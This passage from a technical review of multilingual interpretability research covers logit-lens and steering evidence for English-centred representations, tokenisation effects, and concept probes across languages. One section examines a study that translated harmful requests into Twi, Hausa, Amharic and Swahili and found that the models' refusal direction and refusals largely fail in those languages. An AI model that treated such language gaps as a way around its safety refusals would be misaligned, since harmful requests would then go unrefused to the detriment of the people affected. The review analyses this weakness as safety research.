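Tokenisation may partly explain why English comes first. When the model only had to repeat a word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose at the same time, whereas in most other languages English still rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 per cent of the French words and 13 per cent of the Russian ones. A model with no single token for a Russian word may have to work from the word's meaning. But English also came first when the model translated into Chinese, so tokenisation can't be the whole explanation.

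Later work found the same sequence in other models. *OpenSeal* (2026), which describes language models for Southeast Asia, tested two 7-billion-parameter models on a Chinese fill-in-the-blank task over the course of their training. At successive checkpoints, English dominated around layer 24 and Chinese took over in deeper layers.

The language at the centre seems to depend on the training mix. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) used the lens on three models translating from English into Chinese. In Llama 3.1 8B, English led until the last layers. In a Llama 2 model with extra training on Chinese text, Chinese led in most layers. In Aya 23 8B, which had more balanced training, several languages appeared between layers 20 and 27, with English still the strongest. They included Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Some English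 in the middle layers is expected because the source words were English, but that can't explain the differences between the models, since all three translated from English.

### Content words and function words

Single-word translation is an unusual task. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) instead had four models (Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B, Aya 23 35B and Mixtral 8x22B) write freely in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, generating 720 sentences each. For every word a model wrote, they used the lens to decode words from the model's layers and asked GPT-4o whether these included an exact English translation or close synonym. If so, they counted the written word as routed through English.

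When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat sailing on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but it showed no English counterpart for "du" or "le". More generally, models often routed nouns and verbs through English, while Aya and Llama seldom did so for prepositions, determiners and conjunctions.

The Mandarin figures are the easiest to interpret because no Mandarin word is spelled like its English translation, as "water" is in Dutch. Gemma routed 71 per cent of Mandarin words through English, Mixtral 69 per cent, Llama 55 per cent and Aya 41 per cent. The share falls roughly as training becomes more multilingual, from Gemma, trained mainly for English, to Aya, trained for 23 languages. Training mix doesn't explain why Mixtral's share is so much higher than Llama's, since both models support French and German well and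 the gap appears in those languages too. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models have less room for separate representations, but Aya is half the size of Llama and routes the fewest words through English.

The scoring may also explain part of the split between content words and function words. "Lac" has an obvious English translation and "du" does not, so GPT-4o was less likely to find a match for "du". *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) instead added up the probability of all English function words in the lens output. While a model translated from English into Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, this total rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. So English function words can dominate the middle layers too, at least when the source text is English.

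### A neutral concept can look English

The lens can decode an activation only into words from the output vocabulary. This is a problem because the English words in that vocabulary may match a language-neutral concept more closely than the other words do.

For example, suppose activations have two dimensions, one for the concept "flower" and one for language, and the activation is h = (10, 0), which has no language component. Let the output row for "flower" be (0.90, 0.44) and the row for "花" be (0.70, −0.71). Both rows have length 1, but the English one aligns better with the concept, as might happen with a word that the model saw far more often in training. The logits are 9 and 7, so the lens makes "flower" about e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as "花". This preference for English comes entirely from the output matrix.

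Wendler and colleagues proposed a similar account, and their conclusion that concepts are biased towards English is compatible with it if "biased" means only that concepts are easier to express in English. The evidence for internal translation is weaker, because the lens can't distinguish it from a neutral concept. The lens is also least reliable in early layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) notes that models are not trained to pass middle-layer activations through the output matrix, so it uses the lens only on the last ten layers and does not treat the output as direct causal evidence.

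*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three methods to the same activations to test how much the answer depends on the method. The first was the plain logit lens, and the second was the tuned lens, which first passes the activation through a map trained to predict what the final layer will contain. The third fitted one Gaussian cluster per language to the activations at each layer and, without using the vocabulary, calculated which cluster a new activation most likely belonged to.

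On open-ended exam questions in languages other than English, the plain lens assigned much more probability to English than the clusters did. The gap was largest between 50 and 75 per cent of a model's depth and in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1, where the clusters already favoured the language of the question. The tuned lens also favoured that language.

Neither alternative settles whether the shared space is centred on English. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it may hide an English stage that exists, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. As for the clusters, if an activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, a small language part can be enough to place it in the French cluster, even if the concept part is identical in French and English or lies close to English words. The plain lens and the clusters could both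 be right, since the lens mostly shows which words an activation is close to and the clusters show traces of the input language.

The English signal isn't entirely an artefact of the plain lens, though. Bayazit and colleagues found that in single-word translations between non-English languages, Llama 2 7B gave English words considerable probability, Aya 23 8B gave them less, and Apertus 8B, the most multilingual of the three, gave them the least. The output matrix could also vary with the training mix, so this comparison doesn't show where in the model the bias lies.

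### The reply from steering

Steering does not rely on the output vocabulary when the researcher chooses the direction. Schut and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for each of 72 words in each of five languages by comparing sentences that contain the word with contrasting sentences. They added a word's direction and a second direction for the output language while a model continued an open-ended prompt. They counted an attempt as successful if the new sentence contained the target word and the text did not degenerate into stuttering.

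When the prompt and the output were in another language, directions made from English sentences still generally worked better than directions made from sentences in that language. Schut and colleagues argue that directions from all languages would work equally well in a universal space, so they conclude that the models choose their content words in an English-centred one. The advantage may be small, since they cite concurrent work in which English directions did about as well as those from the target language, or slightly better.

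This is good evidence that an English direction influences Dutch or Mandarin output, which a mere quirk of the lens would not predict. It is weaker evidence for English at the centre, because the English directions may simply be better estimates. Each rests on about ten sentences. Suppose that every language has exactly the same direction s for a word, and that the estimate in each language is s plus independent noise e. The cosine between the estimates in two languages is then

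‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖e‖²)

Schut and colleagues found cosines of about 0.8. Noise half as long as s would produce that value even if the languages did not really differ. If the noise were smaller in English, because the model handles English text more consistently, the English direction would also steer best. The results for figurative language support this explanation, since directions averaged over several other languages steered at least as well as a language's own direction.

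Noise probably doesn't explain all of the English advantage. Adding the matching language direction made the directions for a word more similar across languages, so part of the difference between them is systematic. Making the Dutch directions from 100 sentences instead of ten would be a simple test. If the English advantage then disappeared, noise would explain it.

Activation patching gives another check on the lens. *Language Defaults Before Content* ran both methods on the same prompts, and they mostly agreed on the layers where a language first appears. English and the Latin script rose from layer 16, while Cyrillic and Chinese characters stayed flat until layer 24. This order is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the lens. However, the model may hold a language-neutral concept at layer 16 that later layers turn into English by default, which would be hard to distinguish from a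 concept that is already English.

### Small models rely on English more

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, compared models of different sizes from the same families: Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion. They gave the models multiple-choice questions from three test sets, the largest covering 122 languages. At every fourth layer they used the lens to compare the probability of the answers as worded in the prompt's language with that of their English translations:

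log [p(answers in the prompt's language) / p(answers in English)]

A value below zero means that English is ahead of the prompt's language. In the middle layers, the value fell below zero in Gemma 2B, Gemma 9B and Qwen 3B. In Gemma 27B, the prompt's language was ahead from layer 22, and the larger Qwen models showed a similar trend.

Part of this may be copying. Each prompt listed the answers in its own language, and Wendler and colleagues had found that the input language's probability rises in earlier layers when a model only has to repeat a word. Larger models may simply be better at copying. But the models also differed when Lim and colleagues plotted the activations without the lens. In Gemma 9B, the activations for parallel questions in different languages mostly overlapped between layers 18 and 38. In Gemma 27B, they overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then separated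 by language.

Languages in which the middle layers stayed closer to the prompt's language tended to have lower accuracy. On one test set with ten languages, the correlation was about −0.9 in all three Qwen models. Reading this as cause and effect is risky. Lim and colleagues averaged the probability of each answer's tokens, given the tokens before them. In languages with little training text, words break into many tokens, and the last tokens of a word are easy to guess from the first. This could raise the score for the prompt's language in the same languages where the model does badly. This effect can't explain the difference between large and small models, since models in the same family share a tokeniser.

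The steering experiment gives more direct evidence of a cause. Lim and colleagues subtracted the average activation for 50 questions in one language from the average for the same questions in English, then added the difference at the last token of new prompts in that language. Gemma 2B became more accurate, with the best results when they multiplied the difference by two or three. Steering in the opposite direction made it less accurate. Larger models gained less, and on two test sets steering made Qwen 32B's answers match its English answers more often but tended to reduce its accuracy. The later layers of a small model therefore seem to work better on activations that resemble those for English, while a large model can work without this change.

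Model size alone does not determine whether the English phase appears. Wendler and colleagues found it in Llama 2 at all three sizes, including 70 billion parameters, more than twice the size of Gemma 27B. Llama 2 was trained on very little text in other languages, which may have been too little to form separate representations at any model size.

### Predictions for probes

A simple model makes the consequences for probes concrete. Let the concept direction in English be w, with length 1, and let every other language add its own deviation:

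w_ℓ = w + d_ℓ

where the deviations are at right angles to w and to each other. The cosine between two other languages is then the product of their cosines with English. If French and Polish each have a cosine of 0.8 with English, they have only 0.64 with each other. Under the Gaussian model used earlier for transfer scores, and with a Polish probe that reaches an AUROC of 0.90, an English probe would score about 0.85 on Polish and a French probe about 0.79. English should therefore be the best source language on average, as it was for grammaticality in the small Llama model.

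The model does not predict that English-to-French transfer works better than French-to-English transfer, since the angle is the same both ways. Comparing raw scores can be misleading because concepts are often easier to detect in English, which raises the score of any probe tested on English text.

The model also implies that no language can be closer to French than English is. The answer-correctness probes of Kyriakou and colleagues provide a rough check of this. Compared with local probes, the French probe lost less performance on English than on Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B, as predicted, but lost more on English than on Spanish in Qwen3 8B. The differences are small and noisy, but they suggest that related languages share something that does not pass through English.

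Languages far from English should have large deviations, so English probes should do worst there. The low cosines for sentiment between English and Tamil, Telugu or Oriya fit this prediction. But distant languages usually also have less training text. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that languages with plenty of training text are consistently more similar to English inside the model, and in Gemma 9B the activations for low-resource Yoruba stayed apart from those for the other languages at every depth. To separate the two causes, researchers would need probes for languages such as Japanese, which is distant from English but well represented online, and Faroese, which is related to English but has little text.

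If small models do most of their processing in an English-like space, English probes should transfer better in small models than in large ones. The results so far weakly suggest the opposite. For probes of how difficult mathematics problems are, average transfer between languages rose slightly with size among the Llama models. However, this may be because larger models represent difficulty more clearly in every language. In Gemma, the shift away from English appeared only between 9 and 27 billion parameters, so fitting the same probes to those two models would test the prediction across that shift.

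## The case that English-centric causal models lose the concept in other languages

A shared space centred on English only helps if the model can map a sentence into it. Causal models trained mostly on English may fail to do this for languages that are rare in their training data, so that the differences a concept probe needs are lost across the layers. A probe fitted on English would then fail on Twi, a language of Ghana, and so would a probe fitted on Twi itself, because no direction would separate sentences with the concept from sentences without it.

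### Three things called collapse

Researchers use the word "collapse" for several failures that need not occur together:

- The activations of different sentences become so alike that no probe can separate them.
- A probe gives almost every input the same label.
- The model's answers fail, for example because it repeats the prompt, switches language or gets the facts wrong.

(*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) uses the word for a fourth matter, the drift of a model's written reasoning into English during reinforcement learning while its accuracy rises.)

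Only the loss of differences between activations would mean that the concept is gone. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average activations of the two classes in one language, and let σ be the spread of the scores within a class. A direction w then separates the classes by

d = w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / σ

A layer has lost the concept, at least for linear probes, if d is close to zero for every w. A probe that gives every input the same label is weaker evidence of loss, because a language offset can push all the scores below the threshold while d stays large. Failed answers are even weaker evidence, because a model may detect a harmful request in Amharic but be unable to write a sentence of Amharic in reply.

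The usual measure of how alike activations are is the average cosine between random pairs, and it can mislead. Suppose each activation is h = m + x, where m is the same for every sentence and the x parts are at right angles to m and, on average, to each other. If m has length M and each x has length r, the average cosine is

M² / (M² + r²)

When M is ten times r, this is 0.99, and any two sentences look almost identical. But m adds the same constant, w·m, to every score, so a probe with a refitted threshold separates the classes as well as it would if m were zero.

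Real models behave much like this. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) fine-tuned 21 causal models on English tasks and tested them on the same tasks in up to nine other languages. Qwen3-8B had an average cosine of 0.99 and a mean accuracy of 0.67 in the other languages. BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, had a lower cosine of 0.86 but a mean accuracy of only 0.44. OPT-6.7B, which was trained on predominantly English text and shares little between languages, had the same cosine as Qwen3-8B. A high cosine alone therefore doesn't show that a model has lost anything.

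### From rare scripts to a failed probe

The most detailed explanation of how a causal model could lose a concept starts with the tokeniser:

1. The tokeniser splits words in rare scripts into many short tokens.
2. The model gets little practice with these tokens during training.
3. Its early layers fail to assemble them into words.
4. The sentence never reaches the region of activation space where the model separates the concept in English.
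5. A probe at the last token then reads mostly which language the text is in.

The splitting is well documented. The evidence for the lack of practice and the failed assembly comes from correlations and experiments on English words. The last two steps are largely conjecture.

*The African Language Tax* (2026) counts the tokens per word in translations of the same sentences. English needs about 1.2 tokens per word with every tokeniser, while French needs 1.7 and Amharic 11.9 with Llama 3.1's. Amharic is written in Ethiopic characters, which take three bytes each in the standard computer encoding, so a four-character word has 12 bytes and Llama 3.1 seems to read Amharic almost byte by byte. Indian scripts have a similar problem. According to *BHARATI* (2026), what a reader sees as one character may be three to five code points, each of several bytes, and a word that would be one token in English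 can become five to twenty. Newer tokenisers have reduced the problem, but Amharic still needs 3.7 tokens per word with Llama 4's and 3.0 with Gemma 4's.

Evidence that the model gets too little practice with these tokens is less direct. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, tokenised 3,000 sentences in each of 13 languages and calculated what share of a model's vocabulary appeared in them:

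TAR = (different tokens in the text) / (tokens in the vocabulary)

For Arabic in Qwen3-4B, this token activation rate was 2,469 out of 151,669, or 1.6 per cent. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had low rates in nearly every model, and translations involving them were among the worst. For 14 of the 15 systems, the correlation between the rate and an automatic score of translation quality across 22 language pairs was between 0.47 and 0.72.

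The rate measures how varied the tokens are, not how often they appeared in training. A model that splits Khmer into bytes has a low rate even if those bytes were common in its training text for other scripts. In that case, the model lacks training on the byte sequences that spell Khmer words. Languages with low rates also tend to have little training text, which could explain the poor translations regardless of the tokeniser.

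### When early layers fail to assemble a word

*From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes how early layers combine the pieces of a word into one representation, a process called detokenisation. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied what happens when this process fails. They took English words that Llama 2 7B has as single tokens and split them into smaller tokens. To measure how well the model put each word back together, they took the cosine between the activation at the last piece and the activation for the intact word, both at layer 30 of 32.

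Results varied widely between words and between ways of splitting the same word. The model reassembled "poor" from "po" and "or" (cosine 0.91) but not "error" from "err" and "or" (0.48). Given "advanced" as "advance" and "d", it predicted continuations such as "raft", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word. The model's most likely next token matched the one for the intact word 78 per cent of the time for the fifth of split words with the highest cosines, and 24 per cent for the fifth with the lowest.

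Activation patching showed where models assemble words from their pieces. Busigin and Pinter paired words that end in the same piece, such as "poor" and "error", and copied the output of one attention block from the run that succeeded into the run that failed. Copying at layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53 per cent of the gap between the runs, more than at any other layer. The feed-forward block then combines the attention output with the last piece. Twelve models from eight families all assemble words in these two stages.

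This is causal evidence that a model can lose access to a word because of how the tokeniser splits it, but it doesn't show that the same happens in Amharic. Busigin and Pinter needed an intact version of each word for comparison, so they had to leave out words that the tokeniser always splits, which probably include most Amharic words. Extra pieces also caused only a modest delay. Words in two pieces were mostly complete by layer 2 and words in six pieces by layer 6, with each piece after the third adding less than one layer. If that held for an Amharic word of 12 tokens, and the model had learned enough Amharic to assemble the word at all, it would finish by about layer 12, before the layers where researchers usually probe.

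*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that fine-tuning improved word assembly in Arabic and German but increased fragmentation in Chinese. Before fine-tuning, the model evidently hadn't assembled Arabic and German words as well as it could. But neither study measured whether failed assembly removes a concept such as negation or harm from the activation at the sentence's last token. Attention can still carry information to that token from the separate pieces of a word.

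### Probes fitted in the language itself

If a model loses a concept in a language, a probe for that concept should fail even when it is fitted on that language. Li and colleagues tested this in 2024, and their results are still some of the best evidence for the position. The table gives the accuracies they reported for the two largest models on statements about which country a city is in.

| Languages | Gemma-7B | Qwen-7B |
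|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| German, French, Spanish, Indonesian | 0.99 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Russian | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Chinese | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Hawaiian, Kazakh, Turkmen | 0.74–0.76 | 0.65–0.67 |
| Hindi, Burmese, Kannada, Tamil, Telugu | 0.70–0.81 | 0.39–0.50 |
| Oriya | 0.54 | 0.45 |

In Qwen-7B, the results for languages with little training text vary with the script. Hindi has far more text online than Hawaiian, yet its probe did worse (0.50 against 0.65). Hindi and the other languages in the last two rows use scripts descended from Brahmi, an ancient Indian script, and tokenisers tend to break up words in these scripts. Hawaiian and Turkmen use Latin letters, and Kazakh shares Cyrillic with Russian. In Gemma-7B, the difference between scripts disappears, except for Oriya. This may be because Gemma has a larger vocabulary, which would fit the tokenisation explanation, but the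 two models differ in many other ways.

Place names complicate this interpretation. "Lyon" looks the same in English, French and Turkmen, so the model can draw on what it learned about Lyon from English text. In Hindi or Chinese, it has to recognise a transliteration, and Google Translate may not have produced the usual one. Qwen's developers trained it on a great deal of Chinese, so scarce training text can't explain why its probe was less accurate in Chinese than in French or Indonesian.

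Tamil's score of 0.39 in Qwen-7B and the Burmese score in the smallest Qwen model are both too low to be random variation. The dataset appears to contain each city twice, once with the right country and once with a wrong one. If one sentence of a pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that only learns "this city goes with true" will get the test sentence wrong. That would produce scores below chance, and it would mean the probe could still distinguish Tamil cities from one another. The activations would then have kept many differences between sentences, but not the difference between true and false.

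It is also doubtful that the model had the distinction and then lost it. Li and colleagues found that accuracy in English and other well-resourced languages rose steeply through the layers and could peak at around the eleventh. In the other languages, it stayed flat or rose only slightly. If the model had lost the distinction, accuracy should have risen and then fallen. Flat accuracy suggests that the model never determined whether the statement was true, perhaps because it couldn't interpret the sentence or hadn't learned where the city was. Truth is more demanding than negation in this respect, because a model can recognise a negation without having learned any geography.

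### The English refusal direction in four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues studied a concept with more practical importance, the harmfulness of a request. They machine-translated Do-Not-Answer, an English set of harmful questions, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations, then wrote a second version of each question adapted to local usage. The study used the chat versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

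For the English direction, r_en, they took the difference of means (harmful minus safe prompts) at the last token of layer 16. They computed r_ℓ in the same way for each African language ℓ, then measured how much of the English direction it contains:

retained component = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en) × 100

The retained component is 100 per cent if the two differences are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. A negative value means harmful prompts in the other language lie slightly towards the safe side of the English direction. For Swahili in Llama, r_en · r_ℓ is 4.73 and r_en · r_en is 17.32, so the retained component is 4.73 / 17.32, or 27 per cent. The table gives the results for the literal translations, with the cosine first and the retained component in brackets.

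| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.07 (2.1%) | −0.02 (−0.6%) | −0.15 (−7.4%) | 0.08 (3.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.15 (−7.4%) | −0.03 (−1.6%) | 0.46 (27.3%) | 0.12 (5.8%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.04 (−1.2%) | 0.03 (1.0%) | −0.02 (−1.1%) | 0.14 (8.6%) |

Swahili in Llama is the only case above 10 per cent. Even there, 27 per cent does not mean that the model recognises 27 per cent of harmful Swahili prompts. The retained component is the cosine multiplied by the ratio of the two lengths:

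retained component = cos(r_en, r_ℓ) × ‖r_ℓ‖ / ‖r_en‖ × 100

With a cosine of 0.46, the Swahili difference must be about 59 per cent as long as the English one. For a probe, the cosine matters more than the length does. Under the Gaussian model used earlier for transfer scores, if a Swahili probe reached an AUROC of 0.95, the English direction would reach about 0.78. For Twi in Llama, where the cosine is 0.12, the English direction would reach 0.58, barely better than guessing.

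Oppong and colleagues argue that because the English probes separate safe from unsafe English prompts almost perfectly, the failure must lie in how the models map other languages onto the English boundary. The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A low cosine could also mean that the model has no information about harm in Twi, or that it represents this information in a different direction. A probe fitted on Twi would distinguish these two cases, but the study doesn't include one. Its results show that the English direction transfers poorly, but not that the concept is missing.

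The choice of texts may explain part of the poor transfer. The harmful questions all come from the same set, but the source of the safe texts varies by language. The English ones are from a collection of safety prompts, while the Twi ones are from a parallel corpus for translation, which probably contains many statements rather than requests. The difference between the harmful and safe averages therefore includes topic, length and sentence type as well as harm. Suppose harm adds the same vector, of length 1, in English and Twi, and the mismatch between sources adds a vector of length 3 in each language, with the two mismatch vectors at right angles to each other and to the harm vector. The cosine would be 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, about what the study found for Twi, even though the two languages shared the same direction for harm.

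This can't explain everything, because the safe texts for Swahili and Hausa come from the same dataset, yet Llama's cosines are 0.46 for Swahili and −0.03 for Hausa. Llama probably handles Swahili better, and the native speakers who read its answers also found its refusals comparatively good in Swahili. Running the same procedure on French or Chinese, with equally mismatched safe texts, would show how low the score falls in languages the models know well.

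The mismatch also weakens a finding that Oppong and colleagues take as a sign that the models encode the harmful meaning but don't connect it to their safety mechanisms. Within each African language, the differences for the literal and the locally adapted questions had a cosine of 0.95 to 0.996. But both differences subtract the same average of safe texts, so they would be nearly parallel even if the models encoded only that the questions came from a different source than the safe texts.

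The zero-shot probe scores aren't always consistent with the cosines. Hausa and Twi prompts often got a low probability of being unsafe, as expected. But Amharic prompts got higher probabilities in Qwen2.5 (cosine −0.04) and Mistral (0.07), as did Swahili prompts in Mistral (−0.15). A language offset could explain this, since it would raise the scores of all Amharic prompts, safe or harmful, without changing the cosine. Oppong and colleagues plot the probabilities for harmful prompts only, so their results can't show whether the probe separates harmful prompts from safe ones or labels everything unsafe.

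### Does the failure follow the tokeniser?

If tokenisers breaking up words is the main cause, Amharic should do worst in this study, since it is the only one of the four languages that doesn't use Latin script. The models' answers were worst in Amharic, where Qwen2.5 produced corrupted script and switched into Chinese and Japanese, and Mistral wrote strings that are not Amharic words. But the English direction was at least as weak in Hausa as in Amharic, with a retained component between −1.6 and 1.0 per cent in all three models. Oppong and colleagues list tokenisation as a possible confounder, mainly for Amharic.

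Their plots give some support to the idea that non-English sentences never reach the region where English concepts separate. They fitted a two-dimensional plane to the English activations and projected the other languages onto it. Texts in Hausa, Twi and Amharic mostly formed their own compact clusters, away from the harmful English prompts. But the same thing happened in AfriqueQwen, a model with additional training on African languages. A separate cluster may therefore reflect only a language offset, and two dimensions chosen to fit English can hide differences in the other 4,000 or so.

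Crowding also need not lead to the last step of the proposed chain, in which the probe reads mostly language identity. In the most crowded models that Holmström and colleagues studied, two directions contained 98 per cent of the variation between activations at the layer with the most sharing, but language identity lay largely in the remaining directions. So crowding and language identity can be separate, and direct evidence for that step would have to show that an English probe gives safe and harmful Twi prompts the same score.

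Oppong and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would begin its answer with one of a list of standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or its Swahili equivalent. The average was 1.05 per cent for the literal questions and 1.15 per cent for the adapted ones. These figures are hard to interpret without an English baseline, because a model can refuse in many other ways, and the listed phrases may be improbable even when it does. The paper also cites a coherent Swahili answer from Mistral as proof that the model understood a request and still failed to refuse it, but the note beside that example describes the model's understanding as limited.

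### Crowding increases as training text gets scarcer

*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (Meyer and Buys, 2026) measured crowding in 30 languages and nine models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. It used two metrics, the average cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens and IsoScore. IsoScore is 1 if the activations vary equally in every dimension and falls as the variation concentrates in a few. Unlike the cosine, it ignores any shift that all activations share.

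They correlated the cosine and IsoScore with the amount of web text available in each language. A negative correlation for the cosine, or a positive one for IsoScore, means that languages with less text have more crowded representations. The table gives the values for the largest model in each family.

| Model | Cosine, middle layer | Cosine, final layer | IsoScore, middle layer | IsoScore, final layer |
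|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.93 | −0.95 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.89 | −0.58 | −0.17 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.71 | −0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

In the final layer of all nine models, both measures show more crowding for low-resource languages. The middle layers matter more for concept probes, and there the two measures disagree in Llama and Qwen. Tokens in low-resource languages have higher cosine similarities, but their variation is spread about as evenly as in English. A larger shift common to all tokens would produce this pattern and wouldn't prevent a probe from separating sentences. The middle layers of Gemma 3 12B look more like a real loss of dimensions, although Gemma is the most multilingual of the three families.

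The pattern remained when Meyer and Buys looked only at languages with Latin script, so it doesn't depend on rare scripts, and scarce training text seems to be enough to produce it. Amharic, the one language in another script, was an outlier at every stage. Meyer and Buys attribute its unusual geometry to the fact that it shares no tokens with the other 29 languages. Comparing token pairs can also be misleading here, because text that breaks into a small set of recurring fragments will contain more near-identical pairs. This raises the average cosine even if whole sentences remain easy to tell apart.

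Older work on encoders found a similar gradient. In *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023) reported that the average cosine between sentences in multilingual BERT was 0.49 for English, 0.60 for Turkish and 0.69 for Swahili. The average for Arabic was 0.65, although the model had seen twice as much Arabic as Turkish, and they attributed this to the Arabic script. In XLM-R, another multilingual encoder, the average was above 0.99 in all six languages, so crowding there did not depend on how much text a language had. They also cite research in which the vectors of rare tokens crowded together first during training and seemed to pull the other vectors with them. This plausibly links rare tokens to crowding, but the evidence comes from other models.

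### Removing the crowding helps little

Meyer and Buys also intervened. They trained each model further on text in ten African languages, once in the ordinary way and once with a penalty on high cosines in the final layer:

loss = prediction loss + λ × average cosine between tokens

They then tested the models on inference, general knowledge and mathematics in those languages. If crowding were the main reason for poor answers, the penalty should have helped a lot.

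| Model | Change in cosine: ordinary training | Change in cosine: with penalty | Score before | Score after ordinary training | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.02 | −0.20 | 23.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.00 | −0.69 | 25.0 | 25.2 | 25.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.05 | −0.18 | 33.0 | 36.3 | 36.4 |

The penalty reduced the crowding considerably but added only 0.1 points to each score. Ordinary training improved Gemma's score by 3.3 points even though its activations became slightly more crowded. The models mainly lacked training in the languages. The experiment is weaker evidence about concept probes, because the penalty changed the final layer but barely affected the middle layers.

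The scores support the weaker claim that the models answer poorly. Before the extra training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.4 per cent on the inference test without examples, about the same as guessing (33 per cent). A probe for whether one sentence follows from another would probably find little in such a model, because the model can't do the task.

### Is English-centric training to blame?

The correlation between scarce text and final-layer crowding is strongest in Llama, weaker in Qwen and weakest in Gemma, and the models' multilingual ability increases in the same order. This fits the idea that training mostly on English causes the problem. But *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) found slightly more crowding in multilingual models than in other models, and the difference grew in later layers. Its measure first subtracts each sentence's average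 activation, so a common shift can't explain the result.

Multilingual causal models can also fail on particular languages. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) describes linear probes for whether a verb agrees with its subject, fitted separately in 17 languages on XGLM-1.7B, which was trained on all of them. At the layer and token tested, the probes for four of the languages did no better than chance on held-out sentences in the same language.

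A model trained mostly on English can still keep a concept in languages very different from English. In the negation study, Nguyen and colleagues found middle layers where probes detected negation with perfect accuracy, and the probes transferred well between most pairs of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. One of their models was Llama 3.1 8B, the same model in which the English refusal direction hardly appeared in Hausa, Twi or Amharic. French, Vietnamese and Chinese all have plenty of text online, so the amount of text a model has seen in a language may matter more than English's share of the training data.

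## The case that translation encoders represent concepts in a shared form

A causal model has to learn a rare language mostly from whatever running text exists in it, whereas a translation system learns from sentences paired with their translations, which ties the rare language directly to a common one. According to the fourth position, this tie leads the encoder to represent a concept in much the same way in every language. The main example is NLLB-200, a family of encoder-decoder models from Meta that translate directly between 200 languages.

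### What translation training rewards

The encoder of NLLB-200 receives a sentence and a tag for that sentence's language. Only the decoder receives the tag for the output language. The encoder's output for a Turkish sentence is therefore the same whether the decoder writes French, Hausa or Korean, so it has to contain the information needed to translate into each of them.

*SONAR* (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023) explains why this favours similar codes for translations. Suppose a French sentence x and a Turkish sentence y have the same English translation z. If the encoder's outputs for x and y are similar, the decoder can produce z from either in the same way. The argument from economy applies again, because the decoder would otherwise need a separate procedure for each of about 200 input languages.

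A causal model predicts the next token at every position, almost always in the language of the text so far. Even if its middle layers contain a shared concept, its later layers have to turn that concept into a French word when the text is French. In a translation model, the decoder produces the words, so agreement between languages should be highest near the encoder's last layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the probes for problem difficulty transferred best about halfway through the model.

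Duquenne and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. Training on translation doesn't force the encoder to give translations similar codes, because a large decoder can learn to write the same English sentence from quite different codes. The developers of LASER, an earlier system, used a shallow decoder to make this harder. The 1-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200 has 24 decoder layers, as many as its encoder, so its training may push less strongly towards a shared code.

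Complete agreement would also make translations worse. French "tu" and "vous" both become "you" in English, but a translator into German needs the distinction to choose between "du" and "Sie". An encoder that produced the same vector for "tu" and "you" would lose that distinction. We should expect translations to have similar vectors, with differences where the languages express different things.

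### What reading in both directions adds

An encoder's access to later words matters for agreement between languages because the words that settle a meaning can come later in one language than in another. French translates "bark" as "écorce" in "The bark of the old tree" and as "aboiement" in "The bark of the old dog". In a causal model, the activation at "bark" is identical in both English phrases, so it can't match both French words. In an encoder, "tree" or "dog" can change the activation at "bark".

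In a causal model, a negation probe fitted at the English verb would fail on German sentences that end in "nicht", because the model has not yet read "nicht" when it processes the verb. This would happen even if the model represented negation identically in both languages. An encoder can use the whole sentence at every token, but this advantage mostly disappears when the probe reads the last token.

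Reading text in both directions allows an encoder to represent a concept the same way across languages, but doesn't guarantee it. Multilingual BERT also reads in both directions, yet Chi and colleagues' syntax probes lost accuracy when they were trained on one language and tested on another in that model.

### One vector per token

A standard translation encoder produces one vector per token, so it doesn't replace words with concepts. It turns an English sentence of eight tokens into eight vectors, and the decoder can attend to all of them. The Turkish translation may have five tokens and so five vectors. "Concept level" can only mean that the vectors for corresponding words, such as "chapter" and "bölüm", are close together or differ in a consistent way.

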